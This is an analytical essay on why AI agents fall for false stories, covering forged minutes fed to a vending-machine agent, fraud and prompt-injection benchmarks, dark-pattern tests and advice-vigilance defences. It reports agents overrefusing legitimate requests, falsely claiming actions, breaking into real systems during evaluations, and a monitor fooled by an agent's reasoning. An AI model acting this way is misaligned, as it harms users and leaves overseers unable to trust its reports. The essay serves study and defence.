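Suppose the assistant can now check each claim against delivery evidence, such as the courier's record of where the driver left the parcel, and that 98% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones pass. Out of 1,000 claims, 931 of the 950 genuine ones pass, and so do 5 of the 50 false ones, so a claim that passes is about 99.5% likely to be genuine. The other 45 false claims fail, but so do 19 genuine ones. Since about 30% of failed claims are genuine, the shop would do better to send failed claims to a person than to refuse them automatically.

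This calculation uses the shop's costs and does not depend on what the assistant wants. An indifferent clerk with the same messages and no delivery record would pay the same liars, because the clerk, like the assistant, would be relying on unchecked reports.

### Forged receipts and forged minutes

Suppose the customer says instead that she has returned a coat, and attaches a drop-off receipt. The same fraction determines how strong the receipt is as evidence. If 98% of honest customers can produce one and only 10% of liars can, the fraction is 9.8, and the receipt is as good as the delivery check. If image generators let 90% of liars produce one, the fraction falls to about 1.09, and a claim with a receipt is only 95.4% likely to be genuine. An assistant that still treats receipts as strong evidence would be much more confident than it should be.

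The courier's own record is still useful evidence as long as the customer can't change it. The assistant should look it up using the return number the shop issued, because the number on a forged receipt may belong to somebody else's parcel.

In late 2025, a reporter used forged documents to fool a real agent. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had lent The Wall Street Journal's newsroom a vending machine run by Claudius, the agent that also ran Anthropic's office shop. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no sensors or door locks, according to Joanna Stern's article about the test, which To Vima republished. Stern stocked the machine and logged its contents herself, so Claudius depended on people to tell it what was happening.

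The first version of Claudius was strict with a handful of colleagues, but became less strict once nearly 70 journalists could write to it. One of them cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. For the second version, Anthropic used a newer model and added Seymour Cash, the AI "chief executive" from the office shop. The two agents rejected requests for lower prices until the reporter Katherine Long supplied a forged document about the company's legal status and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything became free again.

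Stern thought the minutes were obviously AI-generated, so a human manager might well have been suspicious. The minutes named people in the office chat as board members, and Claudius could have asked them, though colleagues who were getting free snacks might have backed up the story. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because weeks of instructions and conversation had filled its input. If so, the content of the minutes could still have persuaded it, since an agent that has lost track of its instructions has less to check a forged document against.

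Cash had little chance of catching the forgery. It ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic had already found in its own office that the two shared many blind spots. If a second reader sees the same documents and accepts whatever the first one accepts, its approval doesn't change the odds that the documents are genuine. Procedures helped more. When someone requested a new product, Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it answered. Anthropic wanted to stop careless estimates, not lies, but a rule of this kind brings in information that the customer doesn't control.

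Claudius also acted on reports that it could not confirm. When an employee claimed to have seen several people taking goods without paying, Claudius proposed to message the unidentified thieves and demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. The report may have been true, but Claudius was making commitments without knowing whether it was.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, so more is at stake when an agent is deceived.

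### When the agent's own memory is wrong

An agent's notes about its past are also just text in its input, and they can be false even if nobody lied. In the first phase of the office shop, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that Anthropic says never took place.

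Faulty memory can cause an agent to lose a large sum to a small trick. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent created by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger who had asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000 and attributes it to the agent misreading the request.

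*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, an account by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, gives a different cause. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token to give away, but checked its balance only after the purchase. A reset had erased its memory of a much larger holding, so it assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought and sent it all. The made-up story therefore explains, at most, a gift of about $300. The developer describes the agent as toying with people online for its own amusement, so it may not have believed the story about the uncle at all.

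### How often agents check

Many agents don't check a story even when they could. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated personal agents, which act for a user and can access that user's payments, messages and passwords. The attacker pretends to be someone the agent might trust, such as a relative or a colleague. The attacker can only send messages, and can't change the agent's instructions or what its tools return. An attack succeeds if it costs the user or the agent money, or if the agent gives away sensitive information.

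The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, which the researchers based on real fraud cases and designed with anti-fraud specialists. In one, the attacker plays the user's mother and reports that the father is in hospital. The first request is for a small sum to cover parking and food, and larger ones follow. He and colleagues tested 11 models, one of them (GPT-6) only in Chinese. These are some of the results on the Chinese tasks:

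| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Claims checked, of those it could have checked | False claims of having acted | Attacks that succeeded with prompt injection added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 54 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 64 | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 15.8% | 52 | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 195 | 15.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 15.3% | 187 | 56.2% |
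| GLM-5 with a safety prompt | 36.9% | 31.8% | 221 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% | 246 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% | 120 | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on attacks | 38.8% | 24.7% | 37 | 51.3% |

GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied, with a gap of two tasks out of 160. On the English tasks, the attacks succeeded between 38.8% and 94.4% of the time, depending on the model, and the models ranked quite differently than on the Chinese tasks. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.1% of the time in English, more than twice the rate in Chinese.

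On average, the models checked about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none checked as many as 32%. The models that checked more were not noticeably harder to fool. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still fell for three-quarters of the attacks. Across the 11 models, the correlation between checking and being fooled was about 0.1.

GPT-5.4 seems to have done well partly by refusing too many requests. It wrongly refused 45% of the legitimate requests that He and colleagues had real contacts make. In the refund example, a shop that rejected every claim would also pay no liars, but it would turn away 19 honest customers for each liar. Most of the other models checked too rarely. They carried out more than 86% of the legitimate requests, but checked and then carried out fewer than 28%.

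The tasks come in four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the attacker knows little about the user, and the agent can contact relatives who will deny the story. At the third, the attacker knows details such as medical records and recent payments, and the agent can't reach anyone. Attacks succeed much more often at the third and fourth levels, and He and colleagues conclude that the ability to check is the main defence. The comparison can't establish that, because the attacker also knows more and follows a longer plan from the third level on, with at least five steps instead of at most three. Being able to check didn't help the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, much either. It fell for 72.5% of the attacks even at the easiest level, where the attacker knew almost nothing and a phone call would have exposed the lie.

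At the fourth level, accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the story. Some agents did contact the family, heard the lie repeated, and went ahead with more confidence. In the refund example, an assistant that thinks only 10% of false claims pass its check becomes 99.5% sure of a claim that passes. But if accomplices make false claims pass as often as genuine ones, passing the check is no evidence that a claim is genuine, and the assistant should still be only 95% sure.

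Both the attackers and the defenders in these tests were language models, with GPT-5.4 playing every attacker, including against itself. The simulated payment apps lacked safeguards that real ones often have, such as delays and second confirmations. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the lies. Attacks designed by the best language model fooled Qwen3-8B only 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those designed by humans. The attackers in the models' plots tended to ask for implausible sums straight away or mention things that weren't in the user's records. So even a weak model resists some false stories, and a skilled human liar might do better than these simulated ones.

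### Teaching an agent to check

The simplest defence He and colleagues tried was a safety prompt, extra instructions that warn the agent about such attacks. With it, GPT-5.4 fell for one of the 160 Chinese tasks but refused 55% of the legitimate requests. GLM-5 became harder to fool and checked twice as many claims. But it also made more false claims about its own actions, such as saying it had called the police when it had used no tool. He and colleagues see this as a general danger of safety prompts, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.4 made fewer of these false claims with the prompt, and GLM-5's total on the English tasks rose only from 130 to 131.

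Training worked better for Qwen3-8B, a small model with eight billion weights. He and colleagues trained it against attacks that GPT-5.4 devised and kept revising, rewarding it for each check and penalizing it for each dangerous action. The trained model fell for fewer than half as many attacks and falsely claimed to have acted far less often. It still completed 87.5% of the legitimate requests, most of them after a check, and wrongly refused only 5%. The step-by-step rewards seem to matter, because when the researchers rewarded only the outcome of each conversation, the share of claims that the model checked fell from 25.2% to 14.2% on a smaller set of tasks. This is presumably because refusing is an easier way to avoid losing money.

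The trained model's advantage may be narrower than it looks, because GPT-5.4 also ran the attacks in the final test. Go programs trained against one attack remained vulnerable to new variants, and this model could be too.

Prompt injection had opposite effects on different models. When He et al. had the attacker add orders addressed to the agent, such as to ignore its safety rules, GPT-6's failure rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% and Opus 4.6's fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. A user's real mother would hardly ever write such an order, so a good reasoner should trust the story less after reading one. Opus 4.6 behaved as if it did, while GPT-6 behaved as if it trusted the story more. He et al. go too far in inferring that resisting lies and resisting injected orders are independent abilities. Models that did badly on the stories alone mostly did badly on the combination too (the correlation is about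 0.65), although some correlation is expected because the combined attack contains the same stories.

An operator can also put the checking in a separate program. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that browse the web for a user, all running on GPT-4o, by now an old model. Deceptive pages tricked them into actions such as handing over personal data or downloading unsafe files 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time when the page forged a trusted identity. Before a risky action, the researchers' defence checks whether the page contradicts what the agent already knows, for example by giving a misspelt address for the user's bank. It also checks whether the user's task calls for the action. This second check can catch a prize draw on a survey page that requires a bank card number, which may contradict nothing the agent knows but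 isn't needed to fill in a survey. Wu and colleagues report that the defence cut the attacks' success rate by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time.

These questions would help the refund assistant less. A customer's lie about a missing parcel may not contradict anything in the assistant's records, and the customer is asking for a refund, which the assistant is there to provide. The shop needs new evidence about the parcel, and checking the story for consistency can't supply it.

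### True facts and invented permission

Some misleading stories are false only about what the agent is allowed to do. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, separates three things an agent needs to know about a request: who is making it, what evidence supports it, and whether the user has permitted the action. In one of his examples, an agent has agreed to help another agent check a document. The other agent then asks it to release the document outside the organisation and cites the earlier agreement as a reason to comply, although that agreement covered only the check.

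Boots ran 1,260 trials of such tasks with a small model, Qwen3-4B. He kept the earlier agreement and the new request the same and varied only whether the other agent invoked the agreement. Invoking it raised the share of unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. This is a cleaner test of commitment than the persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, whose control conversation had no earlier exchange. Boots tested only one small model, so the effect may differ in size in larger ones.

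The model still judged the evidence soundly while it asked to do things it had no permission to do, so better fact-checking would not have helped. Software that checks each action against a list of what the user has allowed would have stopped those actions, however the model judged the appeal.

Without such safeguards, someone can trick an agent into paying a fraudster, and who should bear the loss is becoming a practical question. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 RUSI commentary, examines this question and finds that regulation does not yet adequately address it.

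### Stories about what the work is for

A false story can also be about the purpose of a task. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, and gave them to separate instances of Claude that did not have the wider context.

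Genuine security testers ask for much the same help, so the claim did little to distinguish the attackers from honest users. A single instance of Claude could not phone the target and ask whether it had ordered a test. The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them, but no single task would have shown that pattern. The attackers also needed to check what Claude told them, because it sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or discoveries that were already public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

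In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the exercises required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but a configuration error had left the environment connected to the internet. This wasn't deception, because Anthropic believed what it had told the models. But they had more reason to trust Anthropic than any other source, and Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed the false statement.

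In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. The models had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, but their reasoning was biased towards explaining that evidence away. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model individual results from that run, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

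The liar in the refund example succeeds because the assistant has no evidence against the story. Mythos 5 had such evidence but discounted it, apparently because it was so focused on completing the task. An extra check would solve the refund assistant's problem but not necessarily Mythos 5's, since an agent can also explain away the result of a check. Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake more like the one in Boots' experiment. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered that company. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

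Anthropic also concedes that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about its beliefs. The same caution applies to Anthropic's earlier statement that the spies had "convinced" Claude it was doing defensive work. Claude may have believed them, or it may have accepted a convenient reason to get on with the task.

Mythos 5's version of events would also have misled a monitoring program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. Anthropic ran the record past the program and found that it would have missed the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Like Seymour Cash with the forged minutes, the program relied on the account of the agent it was supposed to supervise.

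## Whether having something at stake would make a system harder to trick

Many of the agents in these experiments could have checked a false story but didn't, possibly because they had nothing to lose. A shopkeeper who pays a liar $40 loses that money and has a reason to look harder at the next claim, whereas the refund assistant is no worse off for having paid. On this view, a lack of desires makes AI systems easier to deceive, because nothing gives them a reason to check.

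### Why people check what others tell them

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have a set of mental abilities for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. Listeners want to learn something true, but speakers want to produce an effect on the listener, and sometimes a falsehood does that better. People rely so heavily on what others tell them that they need some way to judge when to trust it. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to walk into us but also watch where they are going, and pay more attention when one looks careless or aggressive.

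People put little effort into checking claims that don't matter to them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each one was true. When something distracted participants at that second step, they tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people automatically accept what they read. But the falsity of a statement about a Monishna had no implications for the participants. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity has obvious implications, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

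This supports a weaker claim than the argument about stakes needs. The participants presumably had nothing to gain or lose from Patrick's conduct as a father, but they could draw conclusions from it. The refund assistant can likewise conclude that if the parcel arrived, the shop owes nothing and its assigned goal requires it to refuse the refund.

Sperber and colleagues also think that vigilance probably evolved. If so, it was produced largely by losses that people's ancestors suffered, and people today can be vigilant even when they have nothing to lose. Training can likewise make a model vigilant when it has nothing to lose, as when He and colleagues trained a small model to check more claims.

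### Paying to go round in a circle

Economists have a different reason to think that a system with inconsistent aims is easy to exploit. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers contract B to contract A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay 1 unit each time it swaps its contract for one it prefers. It starts with contract A and 100 units.

1. It pays 1 unit to swap A for B, and has 99 left.
2. It pays 1 unit to swap B for C, and has 98 left.
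3. It pays 1 unit to swap C for A, and has 97 left.

The agent is 3 units poorer and holds the contract it started with, so it will accept the first offer again. This is called a money pump. Nobody has to lie, because every swap looks like an improvement to the agent. An agent that preferred B to A, C to B and C to A would refuse the third swap.

The money pump works on any system that chooses in a circle, whether it wants the contracts or is merely disposed to pick them, so having desires protects a system only if they are consistent. A person trading with their own savings would probably notice the loss after one round, but simple accounting software could also stop the pump by refusing to pay for anything the agent has recently given up.

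*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how consistent models' choices are. Buchanan and Foster point out that the loss from a money pump falls on whoever the model acts for. Twelve models, none using written reasoning, chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, and answered with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model reliably favoured it. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so at least 95% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86% of the time.

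Options that should have made no difference did affect the models. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on both counts, and measured the effect on the choice between the original two with

score = 2 / (1 + e^|*D*|),

where *D* is the change in the log-odds of choosing the first portfolio over the second. A score of 1 means no change. The models' averages ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, which would turn an even choice into one that goes the same way 94% of the time. If the model already strongly preferred one portfolio, the same change might have no visible effect.

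A seller could use this against a buyer's agent that is nearly undecided between the seller's offer and a rival's, by adding a third offer that nobody should want. The seller could also exploit the order of the options. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models favoured one letter more than 95% of the time on average. That does no harm when the portfolios are the same, but when they differ, a dishonest seller would pick whichever order helped. Buchanan and Foster corrected for order by presenting each pair both ways round before they looked for circular choices, so the models may be easier to pump than their consistency scores suggest.

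Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have two attitudes to risk, one close to indifference and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. An operator can apparently give a model a particular preference without giving it anything to lose.

### What desires would give an attacker

A refund assistant that wanted things for their own sake could also be pressured in new ways. If it wanted to keep running, a customer could threaten to have it shut down. If it wanted approval, a customer could offer or withhold praise. In tests by Meincke and colleagues, bribes and threats had little overall effect on models' accuracy, and a shop would gain nothing by making its assistant more responsive to either.

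The stake would also have to be the right one, because an assistant that lost something only when it paid a liar would do best by refusing to pay anyone.

People have plenty at stake and still fall for tricks. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which misleading web pages made people much more likely to sign up for services they did not want, and countdown timers and low-stock warnings led people to buy more. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that skilled manipulators can get round vigilance by appealing to reciprocity or by building a relationship with the target. Both methods are likely to work better on a target that cares about relationships.

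### People and agents on the same misleading pages

If having something at stake made people much harder to trick, they should fall for the same tricks less often than AI agents do. Researchers have compared how people and AI agents respond to "dark patterns", page designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 web tasks with such designs and collected another 100 from real sites. The designs worked on agents between 60% and 79% of the time in the first set, depending on the agent, and on people 31% of the time. Without the misleading designs, the agents completed nearly every task. Guo and colleagues instead inserted misleading designs into 55 live websites, and found no detectable difference between five agents and 29 people. Several of the same models appear in both comparisons:

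| Who was using the page | Designs that worked, Cuvin and colleagues' built tasks | Designs that worked, Guo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 34% or 38%, depending on the software around it |

People did about equally well in both comparisons, so the results differ only on the agents. One likely reason is that Cuvin and colleagues tested each page they built on an agent and used the results to make the design harder to avoid, which would make the designs unusually effective against agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because the designs from real sites also worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time, and on people only 33% of the time. The software connecting the models to the web pages also differed. Neither comparison included a model newer than GPT-5, so the gap may have grown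 or shrunk since.

These comparisons provide little evidence about whether stakes matter. The people were following someone else's shopping instructions in an experiment, so they probably had little more to lose than the agents did. If they really were more careful, the most likely cause is a habit they formed while spending their own money.

The results for urgency suggest that such tricks can work on a target with nothing to lose. Cuvin and colleagues say that countdown timers and similar designs exploit loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Yet these designs worked on people 23% of the time and on agents 50% to 88% of the time. In one case, a pop-up urged Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone forever. With a small allowance for reasoning, the model dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer.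 With a large allowance, it closed the pop-up but later bought the advertised one after taking the urgent wording as evidence that it was worth having, an inference that doesn't require any fear of missing out.

Across all the built tasks, the larger reasoning allowance raised the share of designs that worked on this model from 38% to 71%, though more reasoning did not have this effect on OpenAI's o3. More of the designs also worked on larger versions of another model, Qwen 2.5 VL, than on smaller ones. That comparison is limited because the smallest version completed only 12% of its tasks and may often have failed before it reached the trap.

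### Models that can judge advice but follow it anyway

Even without stakes, models can allow for a speaker's motives. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, models received recommendations about finance, property or medicine from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they would earn. Wu and colleagues compared the models' responses with those of an ideal listener, who assumes that a speaker tries to maximise

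*λ* × (listener's gain) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's gain).

Here *λ* is 1 for a speaker who cares only about the listener and 0 for one who cares only about themselves. A sensible listener discounts a recommendation more when *λ* is low and the speaker's commission is high. Four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, came close to this ideal, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91.

They did much worse on real material. Wu and colleagues gave three of these models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlation fell below 0.2. Reminding the models to consider the channel's motives raised it, but never above about 0.31. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, so other details in the long ones may have distracted them. Wu and colleagues accept that the correlation may also have been low because the models considered how much the speaker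 knew about the product, which the ideal listener ignores.

Newer models have a similar weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts that one agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" and an artificial six-minute deadline on a message board that the agents had improvised. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

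Robinson and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. A second model, which had the right answer, gave advice at each step. Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%.

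The researchers then asked the models to score the advised action from −1 (it works against the task) to 1 (it is the best possible step). The scores averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice. So the models could usually tell bad advice from good when asked, but they did not reliably use that ability when deciding what to do. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, and suggest that training on human feedback may have caused it. The lack of a stake may also contribute, but asking the models to judge the advice was enough to make them do so. Cuvin and colleagues similarly found that adding a second model to point out misleading designs raised agents' average success rate from 23% to 58%.

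### The price of resisting advice

Robinson and colleagues turned the question into a routine, which they call a vigilance harness. It asks the model three things separately: which action the advice recommends, how good that action is (without showing the model the advice), and what the model would do on its own. The harness then updates a number, *t*, for how far to trust the adviser. If *t* starts at 0.5 and the first recommended action gets a positive score *v*, their rule gives

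*t* = 0.5 + *v*²/4.

When the advice differs from the model's own choice, the harness follows the advice only if *t* is greater than the model's estimated success rate without help. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, *v* has to be above 0.89. A typical piece of good advice, with a score of 0.54, raises *t* only to 0.57, so the harness ignores it. The shopping and code tasks involve only one decision, so a good adviser has no later opportunity to earn trust.

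With the harness, the models' success rate rose from about 31% to 67% under malicious advice but fell from 91% to 74% with good advice. Robinson and colleagues say the harness largely keeps the benefits of good advice, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The guarded models did about as well as models that received no advice.

Whether the harness is worth using depends on how common malicious advisers are. If they make up a share *m* of all advisers, the average gain in percentage points is

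36.4*m* − 17.2(1 − *m*),

which is positive when *m* is above about 32%. An operator who expected fewer than that would do better to let the model trust everyone. Above about 39%, it would do better to withhold all advice from the model. These thresholds come from a small set of tasks and treat every failure as equally costly. In the malware task a wrong step could infect a computer, so an operator might sensibly use the harness even if malicious advisers were rare.

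Any defence against tricks faces some version of this problem. Gluing a thermostat's switch in place would stop a lit match from fooling it, but would also stop it from controlling the heating. A refund assistant that no message could influence would be safe from liars, but it would also ignore a customer correcting a mistyped order number or a manager changing the rules.

The useful goal is a model that accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tried to train one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions, some about academic and professional knowledge and some about safety. If the model answered correctly, they spent three rounds trying to talk it into a wrong answer, and if it answered wrongly, they spent three rounds arguing for the right one. They then trained one version of the model only to resist bad arguments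 and another both to resist bad arguments and to accept good ones:

| Version of the model | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| With a prompt urging caution | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Trained only to resist | 0.7% | 1.2% | 7% | 14% |
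| Trained to resist and accept | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

When trained only to resist, the model kept almost all of its answers to the safety questions, right or wrong. The balanced training worked well on those questions but much less well on the knowledge questions, where the model still gave up about three-quarters of its correct answers.

The models' accuracy before any persuasion suggests why. Balanced training raised it from 72% to 89% on the safety questions, so the model had evidently learned more about which answers were right and could use that knowledge to tell good arguments from bad ones. On the knowledge questions, its accuracy stayed at about 37%. A model that doesn't know the answer has little to judge an argument by except how convincing it sounds. The refund assistant usually doesn't know whether a customer's parcel is really missing, so training it to yield more or less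 easily would change how many customers it believes, but not how well it identifies the liars.
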